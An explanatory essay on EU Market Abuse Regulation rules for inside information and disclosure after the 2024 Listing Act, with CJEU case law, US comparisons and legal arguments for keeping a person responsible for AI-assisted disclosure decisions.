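# Human judgement and AI in decisions about inside information and corporate disclosure

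## Inside information, the duty to publish it, and what augmented intelligence means

Inside information is precise, unpublished information about a company or its securities that would probably affect the price of those securities significantly if it became public. A planned takeover is a standard example, but a lost order or the resignation of a finance director can also qualify. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as the Market Abuse Regulation (MAR), forbids people who hold such information from trading on it. It also requires the issuer, the company whose shares or bonds are traded, to publish inside information that directly concerns it as soon as possible. Somebody in the company has to notice the information, assess it and act, often within hours. AI systems can now do much of that work, and some legal scholars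 want companies to use them as "augmented intelligence", where a person makes the decision using material the machine has prepared.

### The four elements of inside information

Article 7 of MAR, as consolidated in December 2024 (European Union, 2024), defines inside information. Information must meet all four elements of the definition.

The information must be precise, meaning that it refers to something that exists, has happened or can reasonably be expected, and is specific enough for a reader to draw a conclusion about the possible effect on the price. If a finance director tells a neighbour only that trading is "a bit tough", the information is not precise, but it becomes precise if she adds that half-year sales will come in a fifth below forecast.

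The legal test for "precise" information is less strict than the word suggests. In *Finansinspektionen v Carnegie Investment Bank AB* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an email to a Swedish bank that was selling shares in Starbreeze, a listed video game developer. The chief executive's holding company had pledged those shares as security for a loan. Starbreeze's head of communications wrote that the chief executive was now on the company's register of insiders and could not sell, but did not say why. The bank paused its sales, then resumed them. In the Court's view, an investor learns little from a register entry alone but can infer bad news from a ban on selling. The email could therefore be precise even if the bank did not know what the news was. The Court left the final decision to the Swedish judges.

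The email was a few minutes premature, since Starbreeze had not yet opened the register, but the Court held that credible information can qualify as inside information even if it turns out to be wrong. It also called the issuer's own opinion on whether information is "inside" irrelevant in principle, because the test is objective. A company can therefore conclude in good faith that it holds no inside information and still be mistaken. By the same logic, a software score suggesting that it holds none does not settle the question.

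The information must also be non-public. At 2.34 pm on 14 May 2018, a municipal company in Umeå, Sweden, emailed 27 recipients the result of a tender for electric buses, which the bus maker Hybricon had lost. The Hybricon officer who received the email advised a shareholder to sell, the shareholder passed the advice on to another, and by 2.40 the two had placed orders for a total of 104,000 shares. Hybricon issued a press release at 3.22 and the price fell sharply. Swedish courts convicted both men of insider dealing, and on appeal the country's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice when the news had become public. The Court replied that it became public only when the issuer published it as MAR prescribes.

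The scope of that answer is disputed. Mathijs Giltjes and Arnoud Pijls, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When Is Information Public Under the European Market Abuse Regulation?* (2026), argue that it cannot hold for every case. If investors watch a company's main factory burn down and post about it on social media, a literal reading would bar them from trading until the company announced the fire. Giltjes and Pijls would confine the ruling to its facts, though they concede that the key paragraph is worded generally and that the Court did not adopt the looser test its Advocate General had proposed. The safe course for an issuer is to treat the news as inside information until its own announcement is out, even if others have already heard it.

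The information must also relate, directly or indirectly, to an issuer or its securities. Suppose a health ministry is about to propose a tax on sugary drinks. The plan relates indirectly to every listed soft-drink maker, so an official who knows of it may not sell shares in those companies. But the companies need not announce the plan, because the duty to publish covers only information that directly concerns the issuer, and this plan is the ministry's.

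The last condition concerns the effect on the price, for which MAR sets no percentage. The test is whether a reasonable investor would be likely to use the information as part of the basis for an investment decision. A supermarket chain that renews its delivery vans has nothing to announce, while a baby-food maker that must withdraw its best-selling product probably does. The answer depends on the company as a whole, the reliability of the source and what people knew at the time, so losing the same bus order would hardly matter to a manufacturer many times Hybricon's size. (US law uses a similar test, materiality, which is whether a reasonable investor would consider the fact important.) Later movements in the share price can help to check the assessment, but in MAR's recitals, the paragraphs that explain their reasons, the lawmakers warn against using those movements to punish people who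 drew reasonable conclusions beforehand.

The Deutsches Aktieninstitut (2019), which represents German issuers, complained to ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, that the definition of inside information can be read extremely broadly. Although it had good reason to want a mechanical test, it accepted that some vagueness is unavoidable and that companies will always have to judge both the law and the market for themselves when they apply the definition.

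### Why the law bans trading and also demands publication

Somebody who sells at 2.37 because he knows what will be published at 3.22 passes his loss to a buyer who does not know. The European Union bans this, and describes it in the recitals as an unfair advantage at the expense of third parties, which undermines the integrity of markets and investors' confidence in them. A person who holds inside information also may not recommend a trade based on it, or pass it on outside the normal course of a job.

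A ban on insider dealing alone leaves the information secret, and more people tend to learn it every day. Publishing it removes the temptation to trade on it by, in the words of the paper *Disclosure of Inside Information*, "robbing information of its inside character". Publication also improves price formation, since prices can only reflect what investors know. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Duty to Disclose Inside Information* (2021), the duty exists mainly to prevent insider dealing, and better price formation is a secondary aim.

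The trading ban can apply to anyone, but the duty to publish applies only to the issuer. The issuer may also delay publication if it meets the conditions in Article 17(4). Since 5 June 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *EU MAR reforms key developments for listed companies* (2026), it need not publish the intermediate steps of a protracted process, such as the rounds of a merger negotiation, but only the final event. The negotiators still may not trade in the meantime. A company can therefore lawfully withhold information, sometimes for months, while its employees could make large profits by trading on it, so it is important that the company knows exactly who has access.

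### Who handles it in a company

MAR refers only to "the issuer". Annunziata (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Abuse Regulation* that it neither names the person within the company who decides on publication nor expressly requires an internal organisation for the purpose. ESMA suggested such a requirement in 2019 but dropped it a year later, after most respondents said the duty was already implicit. It still warned that issuers without effective arrangements are highly likely to miss the "as soon as possible" standard. Because MAR leaves these matters open, practice varies with company size and national company law.

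In a large company, the business units usually learn first of events such as a customer cancelling or a machine breaking down. At Hybricon, the email reached an operating officer who looked after the contract, and the leak began with that officer. The legal department checks whether the fact meets the definition of inside information and keeps the insider list, which names everyone with access, including outside advisers. Many companies also have a disclosure committee, a small group that can meet at short notice to make or recommend a decision. It typically includes the finance director, the general counsel and the head of investor relations. The board tends to reserve the largest matters, such as a merger, for itself. Investor relations, the department that deals with shareholders and analysts, writes the announcement, sends it out and takes the calls afterwards. In a small company, two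 people may do all of this alongside their other work.

### From man-computer symbiosis to augmented intelligence

Annunziata describes how full automation might work: algorithms identify potential inside information, follow its development, estimate its effect on the price, write the release and send it to the dissemination system, all without human intervention. Augmented intelligence can use the same techniques for much of this process, but it requires a person to take part. Annunziata would insist on this above all for the decision to publish or delay.

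The idea of augmented intelligence is older than the term. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership in which people set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, fix the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers do the routine work that prepares a decision. He had recorded his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six experiments to a common measure, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He admitted that he had studied only himself, but anyone who has searched a data room for the one contract clause that matters will recognise the proportion.

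Licklider observed that in some large computer systems of his day, the human operators mainly did what engineers had found infeasible to automate. He did not count this as symbiosis, because the systems were meant to be fully automatic and people were filling the gaps. A compliance officer who only presses "approve" may be filling a gap in the same way, even if the organisation chart shows them as the decision-maker. Licklider also did not expect the partnership between human and machine to last for ever, though people who cite him for a permanent division of labour tend to leave that out. He thought it possible that machines would one day outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and guessed that the interim might last 10 years or 500.

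Two years later, Douglas Engelbart (1962) supplied terms for the idea in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report from the Stanford Research Institute. He defined augmenting the intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions, and he included executives and attorneys among those who could benefit. His example was an architect who designs a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk". The clerk calculates distances and works out that one window will dazzle drivers on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it. Engelbart listed four means of augmentation: artifacts, language, methods and training. He wanted to improve the trained person together with all of these. On that view, a company that buys a capable system without changing its procedures or staff training has made only some of the necessary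 changes.

Jarrahi (2018), in *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, applied the idea to decisions in organisations, which he described as typically complex, uncertain and equivocal. He argued that AI has the advantage with complexity, where the difficulty is the amount of material, while people still offer a more holistic and intuitive approach to uncertainty and to equivocality, where the same facts support several readings. Disclosure work has all three features. Reviewing ten thousand contracts is a problem of complexity, and deciding whether a customer's hesitant letter amounts to a cancellation is one of equivocality. Language models now handle ambiguous letters too, so Jarrahi's division is better treated as a hypothesis to test than as a settled fact.

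Another approach divides work between people and AI by the type of decision, regardless of which is more capable. *Assistive AI for Augmenting Human Decision-Making* (Gyöngyössy, Török and colleagues, 2024) would let a car brake by itself, given enough testing and public agreement on the risk. Where a decision requires interpreting legal norms or weighing social values, the paper argues that AI should assist and a person should decide. Under this approach, a person should apply the "reasonable investor" test in Article 7.

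### What the person can do, and when

A person can be involved in an automated process in very different ways. With a human in the loop, nothing takes effect until a person approves it, so a finished announcement is not published until, say, the general counsel releases it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A human in command has authority over the whole system. A board in that position decides whether the company uses the system and for what kinds of information, and can switch it off, but it need not see any individual announcement. A company can combine all three arrangements.

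Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, recommend a human in the loop where risk is medium or high and a human on the loop where it is low. These terms are used more loosely than such schemes imply. The paper's example of a human in command is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects an AI system's predictions about safety in a clinical trial, which would be an equally good example of a human in the loop. For disclosure, the timing of the intervention matters more than the label. A supervisor can stop a faulty document search and lose only time, but once the market has read an announcement, the only way to intervene is to publish a correction.

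Two habits of mind can undermine any of these arrangements. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A lawyer shows it when she closes a file because the system marked it "not price-sensitive", although checking the contract in front of her would have shown otherwise. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. A finance director shows it when he overrules a forecast with a better record than his own because he trusts his feel for the market.

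### Five steps and two questions

Disclosure work divides into five steps:

1. **Find.** Someone or something notices a fact in the business that might be inside information.
2. **Assess.** The company compares the fact with the four elements, above all precision and the likely effect on the price.
3. **Decide.** The company publishes at once or delays.
4. **Draft.** Someone writes the announcement, which must be complete and correct.
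5. **Release.** The text goes out to the whole market at the same time.

Consob, the Italian market regulator, sets out a similar process in a 2017 guide, which Annunziata summarises. The process starts well before the legal definition applies, with preliminary information that may or may not become inside information. The steps do not always come in order. A company that delays disclosure has to return to the assessment whenever the negotiations change, and a prudent company has a draft announcement ready in case the news leaks.

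AI can contribute to all five, and it is technically possible for a company to join them into a single automatic process. At which of them must a person decide? If the company puts a person there, with the file open and the AI's recommendation already on the screen, does that person still exercise judgement?

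## What the disclosure rules leave to judgement

Where a rule fixes the answer, a company needs somebody to apply it but nobody to exercise judgement. Article 17 of MAR, which contains the duty to publish and its exceptions, fixes more than it used to. The EU rewrote much of it in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2809* (2024), known as the Listing Act, and the new text has applied since 5 June 2026. An issuer that learns of a fact may still have to answer seven questions:

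1. Is the information precise?
2. Would publication probably move the price significantly?
3. Does the information belong to a protracted process or to a one-off event?
4. If it belongs to a process, has the final event occurred?
5. Is the information still confidential?
6. If the issuer wants to delay, would immediate publication probably harm its legitimate interests?
7. Does the information contrast with what the issuer last told the public on the same matter?

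### From the definition to the duty to publish

The Listing Act did not change the first two questions. A round of merger talks can still be inside information, even though the issuer no longer has to publish it. ESMA points out in its consultation paper *MAR Guidelines on delay in the disclosure of inside information* (2026) that issuers must still assess intermediate steps, because the insider list and the duty of confidentiality depend on the result.

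The third question now matters much more than it did. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/789* (2026), which fills in the details of the new Article 17, describes a protracted process as a series of steps over time that the issuer must at least partly carry out itself to reach an intended result. Selling a subsidiary is one example. A factory fire is not a protracted process, so the issuer must publish as soon as it becomes aware of the fire, unless it can justify a delay.

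Falling sales are harder to classify. Suppose a retailer has publicly forecast growth of 5 per cent, and in the third week of November its finance director sees that sales will fall for the year. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) include forecasts among the protracted processes, with the final event occurring when the governing body acknowledges or approves the forecast. On that reading, the retailer has no duty to publish until its board has met. But a collapse in sales is also an event that happens to a company, and on that reading the duty begins when the company becomes aware of it. During the consultation, a respondent asked what "as soon as possible" means for profit warnings, but the European Commission declined to clarify it, saying the point was outside the regulation's scope. A cautious finance director would call a board meeting for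 the same evening, so the duty would begin at nearly the same time on either reading.

A new paragraph, Article 17(1a), requires an issuer that has not yet published inside information to ensure its confidentiality until publication. Under Article 17(7), the issuer must publish as soon as possible once it can no longer ensure confidentiality. This duty to publish also covers intermediate steps. A rumour triggers the duty if it explicitly relates to the inside information and is accurate enough to indicate a leak. The text does not define how accurate the rumour must be, so someone has to judge whether it meets the test.

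### Delay, and the comparison with earlier statements

Issuers normally kept negotiations secret by delaying disclosure under Article 17(4). They now need to delay only for final events and one-off events, and ESMA expects them to do so less often. An issuer delays on its own responsibility and must meet three conditions: immediate disclosure would probably harm its legitimate interests, the delayed information does not contrast with its latest public statement, and it can keep the information confidential.

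In February 2026 ESMA proposed to delete seven of the eight examples in its guidance on legitimate interests, because they concerned protracted processes. It asked whether to keep the eighth, which covers issuers whose financial survival is in grave danger. It also proposed three new examples. A defence ministry might order a company to keep a contract secret. A company bidding in several similar tenders might not want its rivals to learn the terms on which it won the first. And a company hit by a cyber-attack might need time to find out what the attackers took. That company would have to publish as soon as the market could properly assess the event, even with details missing, and it would have to judge when that was, because log files would not show it.

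ESMA planned to issue the final guidelines in the fourth quarter of 2026, months after the new rules began to apply. Its stakeholder advisory group, the SMSG (2026), asked for interim guidance. It also wanted ESMA to treat the listed situations as examples of a broader principle, not a closed list. ESMA already calls its list non-exhaustive, and an issuer may rely on an interest that is not listed after assessing its own case. However, ESMA wants issuers to interpret the exceptions restrictively.

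Until June 2026 the second condition was that the delay should not be likely to mislead the public, so companies had to forecast what investors would believe. The new condition requires them to compare an unpublished fact with an earlier statement, and a computer can do much of that. The European Commission names seven kinds of communication that count besides formal announcements, including social media posts, interviews, podcasts, advertising campaigns and remarks at shareholders' meetings. Few general counsels remember everything their chief executive has said in public, so a search system has an obvious advantage in finding earlier statements.

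The Commission also lists eight situations in which a contrast exists, such as a profit warning after a published forecast. Seven of them depend on whether a change or difference is "material". The exception covers products and projects that will miss their announced results or deadlines. Software can put the two statements side by side, but somebody still has to decide whether the difference is material.

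An issuer that delays disclosure must notify the authority as soon as it publishes the information and explain in writing how it met the conditions for delay. Member states may instead require the explanation only on request, as the Listing Act now does for companies that trade only on a growth market for smaller firms. Article 17(4a) exempts intermediate steps from the delay procedure. Before the reform, a company that kept price-sensitive merger talks quiet had to make a formal decision to delay and keep a record of it. Now the talks can run for months without any named person justifying the silence in writing. This reduces paperwork, but it also removes an occasion on which the law required someone to decide whether to delay.

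### The lists in Delegated Regulation 2026/789

To help with the fourth question, the Commission drew up a list of 35 processes and the moment at which each one ends. According to Ganado Advocates' *Publication of EU delegated regulations supplementing the Market Abuse Regulation* (2026), it appeared in the Official Journal on 16 July 2026 and entered into force on 19 July, six weeks after the rule it explains. Three entries give the flavour of the European Commission's list:

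- **Agreements, including the sale of a subsidiary.** The final event is the signing of the contract or an equivalent binding act.
- **Capital increases.** The final event is the governing body's final decision to increase the capital.
- **Licences.** The final event is the authority's formal notice that it grants or rejects the application. Draft decisions that the company received earlier do not count, even if they were inside information, and a possible appeal does not postpone publication.

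The list specifies when an issuer must publish inside information, but the issuer still has to judge whether a decision meets the definition. A company that decides on a reorganisation, for example, need not announce the decision if it would not move the price.

The list is also incomplete. For any other process, the issuer must identify the final event case by case, and it may reason from similar entries. Hybricon's lost bus tender is an example. The entry on public procurement covers a bidder that receives formal notice that it has won, but Hybricon lost. The entries on licences, intellectual property and medicines treat a rejection in the same way as an approval, so formal notice of the defeat seems to be the natural final event. (One could also argue that a defeat is a one-off event, which would make disclosure due at the same time.) The European Commission explains in the recitals that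 the issuer must be able to substantiate its choice of event and moment if the authority asks. An answer such as "the system matched it to entry 24" would give the authority very little to examine, so the issuer needs a comparison with the listed entries that somebody at the company can defend.

In 15 of the 35 entries, the trigger is an act of the issuer's own governing body, usually a decision. In one more, delisting, it can be. Another 14 depend on a public authority or a court. The remaining five are triggered by other acts of the issuer: signing a contract, filing one of three kinds of application, or finishing a clinical trial. A company can therefore often determine when it must disclose by choosing when to put an item on the board's agenda.

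The recitals are meant to limit this. If a supervisory board has to approve what the management board has decided, the supervisory board's decision triggers the duty to disclose, but the company should arrange for that decision to follow as soon as possible. If the board has delegated the matter to a committee or an executive director, the decision of that committee or director triggers the duty instead, so a chief executive's signature alone can be enough.

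For these entries, people have already made a business decision, about whether to raise capital or dismiss a director, before the duty to publish arises. Once the minutes record that decision and the company has established that it is price-sensitive, publication could follow almost mechanically. The company makes most of its judgements about disclosure in the weeks before, when it assesses each step towards the decision and keeps the information confidential.

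The entry on agreements is also hard to reconcile with the Listing Act. The European Parliament and Council wrote in a recital that the final event of a contractual agreement generally occurs when the parties have agreed on its core conditions. Under the Commission's list it occurs at signing, which can easily be three weeks later. Most issuers will presumably wait for the signature, because the list is binding law and a recital only guides interpretation. A court could still find the recital relevant.

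### A name on the notice

Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/1055 contains the technical rules for publication. A notice must state that it communicates inside information, identify the issuer and the subject, and give the first name, surname and position of the person making the notification. An issuer that delays disclosure must also record who decided on the delay, who monitors whether the conditions for it still hold, who decides to publish and who provides information about the delay to the authority. The Listing Act did not amend this regulation, and ESMA still cited it in February 2026 as governing publication and delay.

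On its plain wording, the rule on notices does not require a human being to take the decision, although some legal scholars infer that it does. A communications officer can put her own name on a text that the board has approved and she sends out, even if she assessed nothing. The rules on delay go further, since they require the names of the people responsible for particular decisions. But those rules now apply to fewer cases, because intermediate steps no longer need a delay.

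Consob's 2017 guide offers a non-binding model for the internal organisation that MAR leaves open. It recommends that a company map in advance the types of information that could become price-sensitive and assign each type to the business units that will see it first. Those units report to a central function for inside information. When a specific matter looks relevant, the company opens a list of the people who know about it, separate from the insider list and earlier than the law requires. The central function then follows the matter and determines when it becomes inside information. A company could have software do the mapping and much of the monitoring, but in Consob's model the central function is responsible for that determination.

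In 2020 ESMA decided not to propose an explicit duty of this kind. This leaves issuers free to use whatever tools they like, but it also means they learn whether their arrangements were good enough only when something has gone wrong. The new duty of confidentiality in Article 17(1a) has since made it harder for them to neglect their arrangements for keeping information confidential.

### A division for sale

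Suppose a listed maker of kitchen appliances with a market value of €2 billion is considering selling its restaurant-oven division, which brings in a third of its sales. In March its chief executive said on a podcast that restaurant ovens would remain at the heart of the group.

On 2 September, the board authorises the chief executive to look for a buyer. There is no bidder or price yet. The general counsel has to judge whether a sale is already a realistic prospect and whether an investor would act on the news. She could defend either answer. She decides to treat the plan as inside information, opens an insider list and tells the people on it not to trade.

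On 6 October, a competitor offers €480 million for a division that analysts value at €350 million. The €130 million difference is 6.5 per cent of the group's market value, so the price test is now much easier. Because the talks are an intermediate step, the company need not publish them or prepare a file on delaying disclosure. The podcast does not matter yet, because the contrast condition applies only to a delay under Article 17(4). The company may therefore stay silent even though its last public statement suggested otherwise. But the chief executive must not repeat that statement, because MAR separately prohibits market manipulation by spreading false or misleading information.

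On 20 October, the parties agree on the price and the main terms. Under the wording of the recital in the Listing Act, this agreement could be the final event. The company instead follows the Commission's list and waits for the signature, and the general counsel writes down why.

**27 October.** A newspaper reports that the group is "reviewing its portfolio". Most large groups regularly do this, and the article doesn't mention ovens or a buyer. The company declines to comment and checks whether the draft announcement is up to date.

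On 29 October, the same newspaper names the division and the buyer, and puts the price at "about €480 million". A journalist might guess that the division is for sale, but would be unlikely to guess the price. The company now has to publish as soon as possible, although it has no signed contract and the buyer may be furious. Because the announcement must be complete and correct, the company must also state that the talks could still fail.

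If the company dismisses the second article as guesswork and is wrong, it risks a fine, and national law must allow fines of at least 2 per cent of annual turnover for breaches of Article 17. If it had made an announcement in response to the first article, it might have lost the buyer unnecessarily. A system that monitors the press can find both articles within seconds and compare them with the deal file. The general counsel may then have an hour to judge how likely a leak is and decide what the company should do about it.

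After the Court's ruling in the Hybricon case, an employee on the insider list cannot safely trade before the company's notice appears, even though thousands of people have already read the second article. The Nordic law firm Schjødt objects, in *The EU Court creates confusion as to when inside information has been* made public, that the ruling contradicts ESMA's earlier guidance and is difficult to apply. Even on a narrower reading of the ruling, the employee could not safely trade, because she also knows that the parties plan to sign next Thursday, which the newspaper did not report.

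**On 5 November**, the parties sign. This is the final event, so the company must publish. Even if it could show a legitimate interest in waiting a week so that managers can speak to the staff first, it would not meet the other two conditions for delay. The deal is no longer confidential, and the sale is probably a material change to the strategy that the chief executive described on the podcast. The podcast matters here unless the notice of 29 October has replaced it as the company's latest statement on the subject.

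### When the warning is itself inside information

The general counsel's insider list can itself lead to litigation. In the Carnegie case, an email told a bank about an entry in such a list and a ban on selling, and the litigation was over whether that email was inside information. According to the Swedish text of the CJEU's judgment, *Finansinspektionen mot Carnegie Investment Bank AB* (2026), the bank then sold Starbreeze shares for just over SEK 16 million, which spared the chief executive's holding company a loss of about SEK 4.9 million. Eight days after the email, Starbreeze announced weak sales and the departure of its finance director. The Swedish supervisor sought a fine of SEK 35 million.

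The trial court found that the email could be read only as bad news about the company. The court of appeal found it too vague to be precise. In the EU proceedings, Finland and the European Commission sided with the bank, and Germany and Norway with the supervisor, according to the Advocate General's opinion for the Court of Justice of the European Union. The hearing came a year after the Swedish court's request, whereas the bank had resumed its sales within hours of the email. These disagreements are strong evidence that the first of the seven questions does not always have an answer that a competent person or machine can simply look up.

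The Court held that the ban on selling, as a hint of bad news, can make such an email precise if a reasonable investor would be likely to use the email in an investment decision (CJEU, *Monthly Case Law Digest March 2026*, 2026). Hansen, Lidman and Zackrisson (2026), in *The new CJEU MAR-case C-363/24, Carnegie v Finansinspektionen*, were not surprised by the result, but they noted that the Court used the reasonable investor to decide whether the information was precise. Older case law had kept precision and price effect separate. They also wondered how the emphasis on direction fits with *Lafonta*, where the Court had held that information can be precise even if nobody can tell which way the price will move. A company that builds an assessment tool with separate scores for precision and price effect would rely on a distinction that the Court seems to be abandoning.

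The reasoning in the judgment applies fairly well to software, though the judgment does not discuss it. Suppose a system marks a customer file as "potentially price-sensitive" and forty sales staff can see the mark. This resembles the bare entry in an insider list, because staff can see that something may be important but not what it is or which way it would move the price. If the system adds "directors may not sell" or "estimated effect: minus 8 per cent", a reader knows enough to trade. The mark might then be inside information even for somebody who has no access to the file.

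Hansen and colleagues report that the Court also gave weight to the reliability of the source. A flag from a system with an excellent record would therefore be more likely to qualify as inside information than a flag from one that often raises false alarms. Even a mistaken flag could qualify if it was credible when somebody read it. A company should therefore restrict access to the flags as strictly as access to the documents, and should consider putting the people who see them on the insider list.

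A trader can possess inside information without misusing it. The Court pointed out that a trade may be lawful if it fulfils, in good faith, an obligation that arose before the trader had the information. Carnegie sold under a loan agreement it had made earlier, and Hansen and colleagues think this may help the bank in the Swedish proceedings. So a flag can create a problem for the person who reads it without making every later trade illegal, and someone will have to examine why the trade took place.

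### Probability, magnitude and signatures in the United States

Under US law, a company may stay silent about a material fact unless a specific rule or its own earlier statements oblige it to speak. Basic Incorporated publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger, and then announced one. Shareholders who had sold after the denials sued. The company argued that merger talks become material only when the parties have agreed in principle on price and structure. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected that test and held that the materiality of an event that may or may not happen depends on its probability and its magnitude for the company.

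A share trades at $50 in this illustration, and a merger would pay its holders $75:

| Possible event | Effect per share if it happens | Probability | Probability × effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merger, after a first telephone call | $25.00 | 2% | $0.50 |
| Merger, after the board has hired a bank | $25.00 | 10% | $2.50 |
| Merger, with the price almost agreed | $25.00 | 40% | $10.00 |
| Modest supply contract | $0.50 | 90% | $0.45 |

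On these numbers, a 2 per cent chance of the merger counts for slightly more than a nearly certain supply contract. The Supreme Court did not set a threshold, so the multiplication does not settle whether 50 cents on a $50 share is material. The Court also left the probability to be estimated from facts such as board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations. A language model can read these, and its estimate might well be useful, but two careful people could still read the same minutes and estimate 5 and 20 per cent.

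EU law treats an unlikely merger differently. In *Geltl v Daimler* (2012), the Court of Justice held that information about a future event is precise only if the event has a realistic prospect of occurring, and that a large effect on the price does not lower this requirement. The first telephone call would probably fail that test. The EU now lets an issuer wait for a final event before publishing, although the ban on trading still starts earlier. This publication rule is close to the kind of line that the Supreme Court refused to draw for materiality.

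US companies also have a list and a deadline for many events. If the appliance maker were a US domestic company, and the sale a material agreement outside the ordinary course of business, it would have to report the sale on Form 8-K within four business days of signing. Regulation FD, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2000, covers selective disclosure. A company that intentionally gives material non-public information to analysts, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, must publish it at the same time. If the disclosure was unintentional, the company must publish promptly, and within 24 hours or by the start of the next trading day in New York, whichever is later. The period begins when a senior official learns of the disclosure and knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information is material and non-public. An alert that no senior official has read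 may therefore not start the period, though a company that left many alerts unread could be accused of recklessness.

The United States also has the explicit duty to organise that ESMA decided not to propose. Companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission must maintain disclosure controls and procedures that bring relevant information to management in time for decisions about disclosure. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must each personally certify the company's periodic reports. They state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission. They also certify that they are responsible for the controls and have evaluated whether they work. An officer who knowingly gives a false certification can go to prison. These certificates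 do not accompany each Form 8-K, so even in the US system an urgent announcement can go out without either officer personally stating that it is true.

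## The legal argument for leaving the final decision to a person

Neither MAR nor US law states outright that a person must decide whether a particular announcement goes out. Annunziata argues mainly that the law should require this, because he fears that automatic disclosure would create liability problems that national laws cannot solve. In *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation*, the Hamburg law scholars Poelzig and Dittrich (2025) take the view that the existing rules already forbid complete automation.

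Both arguments are about responsibility, so they do not depend on AI being bad at the work. A system that estimated price effects better than any general counsel would make fewer mistakes, but somebody would still have to answer for the ones it made.

### Annunziata's premises

Annunziata reaches his conclusion in five steps:

1. Large issuers struggle to find their inside information in time, because the facts lie scattered across subsidiaries and develop over months. AI can search for them, follow them and compare them with past cases to estimate the effect on the price. Supervisors should encourage this, for instance through guidance and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new systems under supervision.
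2. Once inside information exists and the conditions for delay are not met, the issuer must publish it. A missing, late, wrong or incomplete announcement breaches Article 17, even if a software fault caused it.
3. EU law regulates the administrative and criminal penalties for market abuse but is silent on civil liability. Investors who want compensation must rely on national law.
4. National laws differ on who has to pay. Some make directors or managers liable alongside the issuer in express terms, while others apply general civil law, with its questions about fault, causation and whether anyone could have foreseen the damage.
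5. Those questions become hard to answer when an algorithm has acted largely on its own.

He concludes that MAR should prevent, or at least strongly discourage, issuers from fully automating the decision to publish or delay. He wants augmented intelligence for this last stage, with AI assisting the person who decides.

Suppose the kitchen-appliance maker leaves everything to a system, which wrongly classes the loss of a big customer as unimportant. The company publishes nothing for three weeks, and investors who buy shares in that time pay too much. The supervisor can fine the company under MAR, but whether the investors get any money back depends on the country. If they have to prove fault, the directors can reply that they chose a reputable system and checked it regularly. Annunziata agrees that courts should look at how carefully a board selected and supervised its software. But he does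 not think this settles the matter, because Article 17 requires a result that the company failed to deliver, however careful the board was.

Annunziata writes that a proper comparison of national liability rules would need far more space than his article, and that identifying the problem is enough to rule out full automation for now. He shows that automation would make investors' claims uncertain, but not that the claims would fail. Human decisions also produce uncertain claims, for instance when a careful finance director misreads a contract. But courts have long experience in judging whether a person took reasonable care, and much less in judging software that changes as it learns.

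He proposes two amendments to MAR. The first would require issuers to take appropriate organisational measures to identify and manage inside information. The second would require them to clearly identify who must make the disclosure and what their responsibilities are. The proposals date back to his 2023 book on AI and market abuse. *AI and Market Abuse Regulation*, Annunziata's summary of the book for an Oxford University law blog, presents them in much the same terms. The Listing Act contains neither amendment.

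The organisational duty would let a supervisor act before a disclosure failure occurs. At present, poor organisation matters under MAR only after it has led to a late, missing or wrong announcement. Banks and investment firms breach their rules simply by being badly organised, and Annunziata sees no reason to treat issuers more leniently. Italian law already gives some weight to preparation. Under a 2001 decree, a company can escape liability for certain offences, including market abuse, if its management had adopted and implemented a suitable compliance model beforehand.

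The amendments require less than the conclusion they are meant to implement. A company could name its general counsel as the responsible person, describe her duties in a handbook and still let software publish text she has not seen. To prevent this, MAR would also have to require that the named person make the decision.

### A name as evidence of a decision

Poelzig and Dittrich see no legal objection to using AI to search for inside information, identify it or analyse it. But they argue that an issuer may not delegate the whole task, including the choice between publishing and delaying, because delay is the issuer's own responsibility and because the implementing regulation of 2016 requires both the announcement and the notification of a delay to name a responsible person. They infer that an AI system cannot complete either step without human involvement.

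The rules support human "involvement" better than they support a human decision. The text supports Poelzig and Dittrich's argument for a delay, where the company must record who decided, but not for immediate publication, where a name on the notice is enough. They also concede that, on the prevailing view, a delay needs no formal resolution and no board member.

Annunziata draws almost the opposite conclusion from the technical rules. They rely increasingly on electronic publication, which he considers perfectly in line with automatic disclosure. Because MAR also names no decision-maker, he wants the law changed. A court that had to choose between these views would probably follow Poelzig and Dittrich on delay, but the question seems open for immediate publication.

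### What it means for a company to know something

Poelzig and Dittrich then ask whether a company that is allowed to use AI to look for inside information could also be obliged to. The answer depends on when the duty to publish begins, which German lawyers dispute. Some hold that it begins only when the issuer knows of the information, and others that it begins when the information exists, even if nobody in charge has noticed it.

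The dispute comes partly from translation. The English text of MAR uses "as soon as possible", while the German text uses *unverzüglich*, which German civil law defines as "without culpable hesitation". It is hard to see how someone could culpably hesitate over a fact they do not know. Those who think the duty to disclose requires knowledge also argue that the law cannot require people to publish what they do not know, because that would be impossible.

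Poelzig and Dittrich agree with those who argue that the duty to disclose under Article 17 does not depend on the company's knowledge. The ban on insider dealing expressly covers a person who "possesses" inside information, while Article 17 has no such wording. Their reading does not require the impossible, because "as soon as possible" already allows for the time a company needs. An announcement is late only if a properly managed organisation could have made it sooner. The German supervisor, BaFin, likewise expects issuers to take all necessary and reasonable organisational measures. Poelzig and Dittrich do not consider this a separate duty, since a badly organised company that still publishes everything on time has broken no rule.

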